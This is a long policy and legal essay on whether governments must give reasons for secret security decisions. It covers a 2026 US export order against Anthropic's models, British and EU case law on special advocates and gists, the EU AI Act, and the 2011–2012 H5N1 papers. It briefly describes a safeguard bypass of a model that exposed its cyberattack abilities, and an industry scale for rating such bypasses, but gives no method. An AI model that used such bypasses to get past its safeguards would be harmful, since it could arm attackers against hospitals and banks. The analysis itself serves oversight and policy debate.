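Supporters of the order can argue that the department had no time for a better process. Mythos-level systems can find unreported software flaws and write working code to exploit them. If a bypass had given those abilities to anyone with a Fable 5 account, each extra day of consultation could have exposed hospitals or banks to serious harm. According to Sacks, the order was a last resort after Anthropic had refused to act. Mayer Brown writes, more cautiously, that the department used the tools it had and could still adopt more tailored controls later.

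This is a good argument for acting before explaining, and a spreading cyber weapon would surely meet the D.C. Circuit's test for postponing notice. But if officials did ask Anthropic to fix the flaw first, they had time to describe it and could have put that description in the letter. The argument also doesn't apply to the days after the shutdown. When Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, the emergency had passed because nobody could use the model.

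Because the order was so broad, allied governments and other defenders who had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in important systems lost it without warning. This could have left some computers less secure, a risk that a short consultation might have revealed.

### Questions from both parties

Four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for almost everything that a statement of reasons would normally contain:

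- the factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk, and who had evaluated it
- whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard
- when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether they had given it the facts and a chance to fix the problem
- what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide

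The legislators asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified session if necessary. That offer removed the best excuse for not answering, because the department could have shared hazardous details with them without publishing those details. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology.

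At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Other developers would have learned what the government objected to from a published rule, even a bad one.

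### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A customer brought the court challenge. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

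The department lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit after it regained access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question that no judge answered.

Anthropic's case against the Pentagon lasted long enough for a judge to test the official reasons, but the Commerce Department withdrew its order before having to defend it. A department that can impose an order overnight and withdraw it within three weeks may never have to show a court its evidence, even though the order has already caused harm. Courts sometimes still decide such cases if the same party is likely to face the same action again, but someone has to continue the lawsuit.

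### The terms of the return

The department lifted the licence requirement in two steps. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, removed the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of specific entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the entities as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. A second letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both models, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*.

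The public learned about these letters much as it had learned about the first, from journalists who had seen copies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the June 26 letter credited Anthropic with addressing the risks. But there were two possible reasons for lifting the order. One was the new classifier. The other was a set of promises that Anthropic announced on the same day:

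- to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry

These commitments are sensible, and some continued work Anthropic was already doing. But if the classifier had solved the problem, the government did not need a share of Anthropic's computing power to lift the ban. If the government lifted the ban because of the commitments, the order was partly a bargaining tool. Another company in the same position would want to know whether a technical fix would be enough or whether it would have to negotiate.

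### The executive order and the secret framework

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set a new policy on reviewing AI models, on 2 June, before Lutnick sent his first letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as advanced, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

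The order requires officials to explain very little. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide whether to share them. The order contains no duty to give reasons for blocking a model, because its text gives nobody the power to block one. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights a company could enforce in court. But it leaves existing powers in place, and ten days later Lutnick used one of them to require a licence.

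In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A developer that declines a review therefore risks an is-informed letter, and there is no published standard for when one will be sent.

The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. News outlets differed on whether the largest developers had seen the framework before a White House meeting in August. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies and Meta had not yet seen details.

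*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). There is a reasonable case for classifying the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but that case does not extend to the procedure, such as how long a review takes or whether a developer sees the results. A small company that was not invited to the meeting may have to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose rules it cannot read.

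### GPT-5.6 and restriction by request

OpenAI's experience shows how the government can restrict a model without issuing an order. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company said in early June it would take part in the voluntary reviews. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company, reports that the government had asked for the limited launch after previewing the models. OpenAI called it a short-term step toward broader availability in the following weeks.

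This was far less disruptive than withdrawing a model that customers already depended on, but it left outsiders with less to examine. The letter to Anthropic at least cited two legal provisions, which lawyers could criticise and a customer could challenge. A request needs no legal basis, and a company that agrees to one has nothing to appeal. OpenAI presumably knew more than the public about the government's concern, but it needed the agency's goodwill and had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it had little reason to complain publicly.

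### Proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if the testing found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

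Other proposals would change less:

| Proposal | What it would have changed in June |
|---|---|
| Amodei: a statutory power to block, based on third-party tests | An outside assessment of Fable 5 would have existed before the order. |
| Rozenshtein: a licensing framework from Congress with standards and a defined process | The department would have had to apply a standard that Congress had approved. |
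| Mayer Brown: a published export control with technical parameters, once officials have identified them | Every developer would have known which abilities concerned the government. |
| Just Security: public guidance on the threat and how to fix it | Anthropic would have known what it had to do to get the order lifted. |

Amodei's proposal is the most useful for reason-giving, because a third-party assessment is a document that the company can answer and a court can read. However, the process may be too slow. Researchers may discover a bypass days after a model passes its tests, so the law would also need an emergency power, which officials would be tempted to use in every case.

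Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a standard can be public without revealing any particular method. However, it would restrain the same companies that are writing it. Anthropic's defence in June also depended on the first criterion, which becomes more lenient as other models improve.

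An emergency power could borrow from the SEC's procedure for delaying reports of cyberattacks, in which permission to delay expires unless an official renews it. A thirty-day limit would have been too long to help Anthropic, since the order against it lasted eighteen days. Requiring a written summary of the reasons within two or three days would have been more useful, because Anthropic could then have sent the department its comparison with other models in the first week.

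## AF and ZZ: special advocates and the gist in British and European courts

In the United States, officials must usually disclose their unclassified evidence, but courts have not settled what happens when a decision depends on classified evidence. In the most serious cases, British and European courts require officials to tell the person the gist of their grounds. Officials who refuse cannot rely on those grounds in court.

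### Control orders and the case of AF

From 2005, Britain's Home Secretary could impose a control order on someone suspected of involvement in terrorism without charging them with a crime. Some orders came close to house arrest. By June 2009 the government had used them against 38 people, seven of whom had absconded, according to *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), a judgment of the House of Lords, which was then the country's highest court.

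AF, who had British and Libyan nationality, received his first order in May 2006. The government told him he had links with Islamist extremists, and he showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides agreed that the disclosed evidence did not justify the order. The real case against him was in closed material, which the judge could read but AF could not. AE, an Iraqi in a linked appeal, was told more. The government said he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain. But almost all the allegations were this general, so he could only deny them.

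The Lords took their rule from *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered eleven people whom Britain had detained without trial. The court, which sits in Strasbourg and is not part of the EU, accepted that a state may keep its sources and even most of its evidence secret, but the detainee must know enough about the allegations to give "effective instructions" to the lawyer who will see the rest. If the government alleges that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. But if the government discloses only general assertions, and the decision rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material, the hearing is unfair.

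All nine judges in AF's case applied this rule to control orders, however strong the secret evidence was, and allowed the appeals. If a judge found that someone knew too little, the judge would not force the Home Secretary to reveal secrets. She could either disclose more or stop relying on the material, though she would lose the order if the material was crucial.

Baroness Hale had said in an earlier case that authorities in other countries, "if pushed", find they can disclose more than they first thought. US agencies also found they could disclose more when Ralls and the People's Mojahedin took them to court. If the British government could not disclose more, it could formally suspend the right to a fair hearing or ask Parliament to override it explicitly. Lord Scott thought the government had been unwilling to face the political consequences of either.

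### Evidence that looks unanswerable

The judges disagreed about whether the rule would make decisions more accurate. Some lower courts had thought that a hearing could be fair without a gist if the secret evidence was too strong for any reply to change the result. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, answered that it is "seductively easy" to think a case has no answer when you have heard only one side. Lawyers often see a confident witness collapse after ten minutes of well-informed questions.

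Lord Hoffmann agreed to follow the Strasbourg court only because Britain had promised to accept its judgments. He thought its rule was wrong and might destroy the control order system. In his experience, evidence that seems irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is irrefutable. He added that a justice system might not protect the public if it freed a thousand guilty people to avoid convicting one innocent person.

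Hoffmann's point about frequency is fair, but ordinary trials may be a poor guide to secret ones. An intelligence officer who expects no reply from the suspect has less reason to check the evidence than a police officer who expects a hostile cross-examination. The government also needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion, which an innocent meeting can easily provide until somebody explains it.

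Lord Phillips, who wrote the leading opinion, partly agreed with Hoffmann. He believed judges and special advocates could have made an exception for unanswerable cases with little risk of injustice. He still preferred a firm rule, because judges cannot reliably tell overwhelming evidence from a misunderstanding, and because unexplained sanctions cause resentment among the person's family and friends as well. He also wrote that the public needs to see justice done "rather than being asked to take it on trust".

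### Inside a closed hearing

A special advocate represents a person's interests in the parts of a case that the person may not attend. The Attorney General appoints an independent lawyer to the role, and the person can suggest a name. The special advocate is not the person's own lawyer and owes them no professional duty.

The procedure is clearest in the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British court that hears immigration cases involving secret evidence. Two judgments describe it in detail, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) and the UK Supreme Court's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011). A case runs roughly like this:

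1. The government hands over the evidence it is willing to disclose. The special advocate, who has seen nothing secret yet, meets the person and his ordinary lawyers and learns his side of the story.
2. The government gives the closed material to the court and the special advocate, with its reasons for secrecy and, if possible, a summary for the person. From then on, the special advocate may not discuss the case with him unless the court permits it. The government hears about any request for permission and may object. The person can still write to the special advocate through his lawyer, but the special advocate may only acknowledge the letter.
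3. The special advocate argues for releasing some of the material, for instance because it is already public, or proposes a gist. This usually takes two or three weeks.
4. The judge settles any remaining disagreement at a hearing that the person cannot attend.
5. The court hears the open evidence with everyone present. The person and his lawyers then leave, and the special advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses on the rest.
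6. The judge writes an open judgment for everyone and, if necessary, a closed one for the government and the special advocate.

Much of the argument over a gist is about how precise it should be. In the earlier example, a classified report wrongly places a company's engineer at a Chinese military laboratory in March. The government might offer only that the company has "links with a foreign military", which is too vague for the company to answer. The special advocate might ask for "an engineer visited a military laboratory in March", which the company could check against its leave records. If only two people knew about the supposed visit, the government would object that the month gives away its source. The two sides might settle on "in the first half of the year", which protects the source better but makes an alibi harder to prove.

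Special advocates can do a good deal without the person's help. Mr Justice Ouseley, who heard several of these cases, wrote in 2008 that they can usually test how reliable and consistent the evidence is and suggest innocent interpretations. But they cannot supply an explanation that only the person knows.

### What special advocates complained about

In AF's case the special advocates set out, probably for the first time in public, how judges decided whether to release closed material. The principles strongly favoured the government:

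- Judges did not weigh the harm from disclosure against the unfairness of secrecy.
- A document's being helpful to the person was no argument for showing it to him.
- Judges assumed that anything he learned would reach the whole world.
- Disclosure counted as harmful even if it merely hardened a suspicion he already had. A man who suspected that the state was tapping his phone could not be told that he was right.
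- Judges needed very convincing material before they would reject the Security Service's view of the risk.

The special advocates said judges upheld the vast majority of the government's objections as a result. Hale, who two years earlier had expected the procedure to produce fair hearings in most cases, admitted she had been "far too sanguine".

The gist rule partly makes up for this. Even a judge who agrees with all of the government's objections must still ask whether the person knows enough to answer. But the rule guarantees only a minimum, and it doesn't help a person who has received a usable gist but would also benefit from a document in the closed file.

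Special advocates also had few resources. In 2010 their support office had five lawyers and three administrators. It was part of the government's own legal department, separated by internal barriers that the UK Supreme Court considered adequate. Official guidance said special advocates could in principle call witnesses, but that none had ever done so in the immigration court. Not calling witnesses would be a serious weakness in a dispute about an AI model, because a lawyer could probably not judge a secret test report alone.

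### ZZ and the essence of the grounds

ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, lived lawfully in Britain from 1990 to 2005 with his British wife, and they had eight children. The Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence while ZZ was visiting Algeria, and officials turned him away when he came back in 2006. The immigration court found that he had been involved with the Armed Islamic Group, an Algerian terrorist network, in the mid-1990s. It conceded that he had learned little of the case against him and nothing about "the critical issues". It rejected his denials for reasons it gave only in its closed judgment.

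EU law entitled ZZ to know the grounds "precisely and in full" unless this was contrary to state security. Britain's Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg whether that exception allowed the government to withhold even the essence of the grounds. The Luxembourg court answered with two separate requirements.

One requirement is that the authority prove that disclosure would harm state security. A judge must examine this independently, with no presumption in the authority's favour. If the judge is not persuaded and the authority still refuses to disclose, the judge must decide the case on the disclosed material alone. This is much stricter than the principles the British special advocates had described in 2009.

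The other requirement is that the person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event", even when the need for secrecy is real. The evidence can stay secret if disclosing it would endanger someone's life or reveal how the security services work, but the judge must then consider whether to give it less weight because the person could not answer it. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that when the case returned to London in January 2014, the Court of Appeal accepted that the need to protect evidence could not justify hiding the essence of the grounds.

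The ruling does not settle what should happen when disclosing even the essence of the grounds would expose the source. The Court of Justice told national courts to draw "appropriate conclusions" from a failure to disclose but did not say what those were. Presumably the government would have to drop the ground, as it would in a control order case, and admit a man it had good reason to exclude.

### Kadi II and reasons specific enough to answer

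In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a United Nations committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The Luxembourg court annulled the freeze in 2008 because he had received no evidence and no hearing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then obtained a summary of the UN committee's reasons and sent it to Kadi. After reading his reply, it kept him on the list without having seen the evidence behind the summary.

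The court ruled on the second listing in July 2013. Its judgment, available free on BAILII, requires the Commission to disclose at least the summary, consider the reply carefully and impartially, and give "individual, specific and concrete reasons" for its decision. The judges went through the summary reason by reason, which shows how much detail they expected.

| Reason in the summary | Detailed enough? | Why |
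|---|---|---|
| Kadi owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. | No | It did not name the firms or the extremists, or say when this happened. |
| Kadi ran a foundation that operated under an organisation bin Laden had helped to found. | Yes | It named the foundation and described his role and the alleged link. |
| Kadi was a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia. | Yes | It named the bank and described the plot, even though it called the planning only a possibility. |

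By this standard, the Pentagon's one-line statement that Tencent is "indirectly affiliated" with China's army would almost certainly be too vague.

A specific reason also needs evidence. The Commission has to show that at least one sufficient reason is true, and the listed person does not have to prove it false. The Commission could not do this for Kadi because it had only the summary. In its press release, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), the court said the EU could not restrict him without evidence to substantiate his involvement in terrorism. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

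The judges also refused to let officials keep secrets from the court. Officials may withhold evidence from the listed person only if the judges agree there is good reason, and a summary may then take its place. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the court gave the listed person no part in that assessment. Without a special advocate, the judges would hear only from the side that wants secrecy.

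The court did allow officials to put someone on the list before giving reasons, because a warning would give the person time to move the money. But before deciding to keep the person on the list, officials must disclose their reasons and consider the person's reply.

### Tariq and lower stakes

Kashif Tariq was a British immigration officer. In August 2006 police investigating a plot to blow up transatlantic flights arrested his brother and his cousin. They released the brother without charge, and a court later convicted the cousin of conspiracy to murder. Nothing suggested that Tariq was involved, but the Home Office suspended him and then withdrew his security clearance. He sued for racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself partly with evidence he could not see.

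The UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that he had no automatic right to a gist detailed enough to answer. The majority gave several reasons for treating him differently from AF:

- Detention and control orders take away a person's liberty. Tariq was claiming damages.
- He had chosen a job that required vetting. In Lord Hope's words, he was "a volunteer, not a conscript".
- Vetting works only if the people who supply information can trust that it will stay secret.
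- If the Home Office had to choose between disclosing secrets and losing, it might have to pay people whose claims had no merit.

Tariq knew the general case against him, which was that relatives or their associates might press him to smuggle something past airport security or find out whom the authorities were watching. He could respond by describing how close he was to them. He probably knew more about his case than AF did about his own, although the court held that Tariq was entitled to less disclosure.

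Lord Kerr dissented. He thought that defeating a claim with evidence hidden from the claimant denied the claimant a fair trial, and that only Parliament could permit this, in unambiguous words. The "volunteer" argument is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who applies for a sensitive job accepts secret vetting but does not agree to let the employer discriminate.

An incident early in Tariq's case shows why claims of secrecy need testing. A minister ordered the employment tribunal to remove one paragraph from its written reasons and shorten another before Tariq saw them. Two months later Tariq received the full version, and Lord Mance could see little in the restored passages that bore on national security. He guessed that the special advocate had got them released.

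The stakes matter because courts weigh the right to a fair hearing against security, and the more a person stands to lose, the stronger the need for secrecy must be to outweigh that right. But a court may require disclosure even when liberty is not at stake. ZZ, like Tariq, was not in detention, yet two years after Tariq lost, the Luxembourg court held that ZZ must be told the essence of the grounds for the decision against him.

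An AI company is hard to place on this scale. Lord Mance grouped asset-freezing orders with detention because a freeze can leave a family almost unable to function. A large developer that had to withdraw one model would not suffer comparable harm, though a small company with a single product might. If a ministry removed a chief executive on security grounds, the case would be closer to Tariq's than to AF's, and in Britain the executive might get only a general description of the concern.

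### Closed hearings after 2013

On the day it decided Tariq's case, the Supreme Court refused to extend closed hearings to ordinary civil claims. Former detainees were suing the security services for damages, and the government wanted to use secret evidence in its defence. New Law Journal's *Civil procedure* (2011) reports that the court ruled only Parliament could introduce such a fundamental change. Until it did so, neither side could use a document that was too sensitive to disclose.

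In the Justice and Security Act 2013, Parliament allowed the higher courts to hold closed hearings in civil cases. A British AI company challenging a secret government order would probably face this procedure. It lets the government defend a decision it could not otherwise explain. It can also help a claimant whose best evidence is in the government's files, but only if the special advocate finds it.

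Ouseley, by then retired, reviewed the Act's first five years in a report the government published in 2022. He made several recommendations for supporting special advocates better, so the complaints of 2009 had evidently persisted. He knew the system well, but he was not a complete outsider, since he had ruled in 2007 that AF had enough protection even though the essence of the case against him was secret.

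Hoffmann's fear that the gist rule would destroy control orders is hard to test, because Parliament had several reasons for replacing them with a milder regime in 2011. The new regime also uses closed material and special advocates, according to a judgment in the legal database Lexploria, so the government evidently still found the procedure workable under the stricter rule.

### The EU's duty to give reasons and the AI Act

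EU institutions have a much broader duty to explain their decisions than US agencies do. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every legal act to state its reasons. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual decision against them and the right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. Companies have relied on these principles for decades, mostly in competition cases.

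They also apply to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. EU courts usually take more than a year to decide a case, so they have not had time to rule on how much the Commission must disclose when it uses the power.

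The Act borrows its procedure from an older product safety regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible. A Commission decision written like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would very likely fail in court.

The Act gives little guidance on when a withdrawal is justified. It allows measures to reduce a risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission's statement of reasons would therefore have to explain what the Commission found and why a lesser measure would not have been enough.

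Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission and others who enforce the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. It mainly stops them from passing information on, and does not cancel the duty to give the provider reasons. The Commission could therefore send the provider a full explanation and publish a much shorter one.

Suppose the Commission withdraws a model because it helped untrained people with a dangerous laboratory step. Giving only "serious biological risk" as the reason would be as vague as the allegation about Kadi's Albanian firms. To meet the standard in *Kadi II*, the Commission would probably have to identify the model version it tested, the kind of help the model gave and the safeguard that failed. It could still leave the laboratory protocol out of the public statement of reasons.

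The case would be harder if a member state's intelligence service warned the Commission that a hostile government was using the model, but refused to share its evidence. As with Kadi, the Commission would have only a summary it could not verify. If the provider denied the claim and the Commission could produce nothing more, the court would have to disregard that reason, even if it was true.

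## The bird flu papers of 2011–2012: when the reason is itself hazardous

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to leave important details out of two papers on bird flu. The scientists who wrote them already knew those details, so they could answer the case for secrecy far better than AF or Kadi could answer the cases against them. Explaining the decision to everyone else was harder, because the government couldn't justify withholding a dangerous finding without saying something about it, which might help the people it was worried about.

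### Two experiments with ferrets

H5N1 influenza mainly infects birds and rarely infects people, but by early 2012 about 60% of people with known infections had died. Scientists had been unsure whether the virus could ever spread easily among mammals. Then two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

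Both papers described some of the genetic changes involved. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses could watch for those changes and perhaps get early warning of a pandemic, but an attacker could use the same information to try to start one.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which can only advise, to review the papers. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board has up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed.

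On 20 December, NIH announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but not "the methodological and other details that could enable replication". The board also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the research and their safety precautions more fully. The health department agreed and sent these recommendations to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. The journals held the papers back while the discussion continued, and in January the researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work.

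### The board's published explanation

On 31 January 2012, 22 board members explained their recommendation in *Science*. They feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" develop similar viruses for harmful purposes. If such a virus spread among people and stayed as deadly as H5N1, they wrote, it might cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. They acknowledged that the research had clear benefits, but thought society could get most of them from the basic result alone. They also said that their recommendation was unanimous and that they had considered the harm it might do as a precedent.

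This was a good gist because, without knowing the mutations, other scientists could use it to argue that the board had underestimated the value of the details or that leaving them out would not work. The article was less informative about probability. Its authors called the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" but did not estimate how likely anyone was to attempt an attack or succeed. They noted that such estimates are difficult because they depend on an attacker's intentions and abilities.

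The board explained itself much more fully than Lutnick did to Anthropic, possibly because it had less power. Lutnick could threaten penalties, but the board had to persuade two editors and a Dutch laboratory.

### Explaining a danger without spreading it

Bostrom's categories of information hazard help explain why the board could say so much. The methods and mutations were a data hazard, so the board could withhold them and still give its reason. The discovery that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was closer to an idea hazard, because a would-be attacker could learn from it that the project was not hopeless. That discovery was the board's reason, so the board could not explain itself without revealing it. It chose to publish the discovery as a warning to health agencies. Secrecy would probably have failed anyway, because scientists had already heard about the results at a conference.

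The explanation also created an attention hazard. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to choose from, and that defenders narrow the search when they reveal what worries them most. A clumsy attempt to suppress information can make this worse by suggesting that the information is valuable. The papers might otherwise have interested few people outside virology and public health, but the government's request made it known worldwide that two laboratories had results too dangerous to print.

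Even if officials had tried to settle the matter privately with the editors, readers would have asked what was missing, because scientific papers normally include methods. No known attack has used either paper, but biological attacks are rare in any case, so this is weak evidence that the publicity was harmless.

Bostrom's categories provide no method for weighing these hazards against the harm that withholding information can do. Much of the criticism of the board concerned that harm.

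### The channel for vetted readers

The December plan depended on a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, which the government said it was working on. Laboratories that track bird flu needed to know the mutations to defend against the danger, much as Anthropic needed the details of the Fable 5 bypass. If the government could not share the details securely, leaving them out would keep them from defenders as well as attackers.

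The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. Then they considered what a channel would require:

- criteria for deciding who could see the details
- an organisation to apply the criteria
- a secure way to send the details to laboratories around the world
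- some assurance that the recipients would keep them confidential

They concluded that nobody could set this up quickly enough to make publishing redacted papers workable. They preferred full publication after a delay for a laboratory safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

The official statements refer to legal obstacles only in general terms, but export control was probably one of them. US export rules largely exempt research that scientists are free to publish. Scientists who agree to withhold part of their research may lose the exemption for that part and need a licence to send it to a foreign laboratory. In its March 2012 policy on risky biological research, the US government warned that restricting publication could have implications under these rules. Freedom of information law was another possible obstacle, because an agency that held the unclassified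 details might have had to release them on request. Classifying the details would have avoided that problem but shut out many of the foreign health officials who needed them.

A US list of approved readers also posed a diplomatic problem. Laboratories depend on virus samples from countries where H5N1 circulates, and a 2011 WHO agreement linked the supply of samples to a share in the benefits. WHO warned that December that the research must not undermine the agreement. The list might have made those countries less willing to send samples.

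Some participants in Geneva thought that omitting the details was futile as well as impractical. The teams had not used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This argument is strong as applied to well-equipped government laboratories. A complete beginner probably could not have used even the full papers, so omitting the details would mainly have hindered people who could follow a published method but not devise one. The participants' report does not estimate how many such people there were.

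### The reversal in March

The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 to examine revised versions of both papers (NSABB, 2012). The members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The board published the reasons of both sides.

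| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it in the near term? | Probably not. The mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes. The modified virus spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original. |
| Would the details help to monitor wild viruses? | They might, and they could also inform decisions about vaccine stockpiles. | Probably not soon. Wild viruses may evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract laboratories from more important ones. |

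The majority added that withholding the details could damage international cooperation on influenza. Both sides still wanted a secure channel for future cases.

They disagreed mainly about a fact. In their January article, the members had written that one of the modified viruses remained highly pathogenic. By March, most of them no longer thought that either paper described a virus with both dangerous properties. The board attributed the change partly to new data and clarifications that the researchers had presented in Geneva in February. Giving the researchers a chance to reply before December might therefore have prevented some of the dispute.

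On 20 April Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that he and the health secretary had accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Any virologist could then check the majority's claim about the viruses. If the minority had won, outsiders could not have checked its claim without the details it wanted to withhold.

### The classified briefing and Osterholm's letter

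The board gave unusually detailed reasons but did not explain what part the security briefing had played. Collins listed "relevant security information" among the things the board had considered, without saying whether it made an attack seem more or less likely.

The majority's published reasons were scientific and diplomatic, and they may have been enough on their own, as the public evidence was in the TikTok case. But a judgement that nobody could misuse a paper in the near term depends partly on who might try and what skills they have, and intelligence agencies may have told the board something about both. An outsider cannot tell whether the briefing reassured the majority or made no difference.

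One member, Michael Osterholm, thought it was nearly worthless. Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He set out his objections in a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, and copied the other members. An anonymous source leaked the letter to *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The fullest accounts of the letter and Patterson's reply come from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own centre publishes.

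Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", as reported in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He did not allege a sinister motive, but thought officials mainly wanted to get the government out of a dilemma. He made several specific complaints:

- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
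- Nobody involved in frontline monitoring of H5N1 spoke, although the value of the papers for monitoring was a main argument for publishing them.
- The security briefing was among the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. It did not cover careless researchers who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories, or extremists who might release a virus among pigs.

Patterson rejected the charge of bias, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She replied that members had received the draft agenda on 21 March and that NIH had found no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from WHO and the US agriculture department had brought expertise in monitoring, and that Osterholm himself had presented some of the views he called missing. She was not allowed to discuss the briefing's contents, but said many members had told her they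 found it "thorough and helpful".

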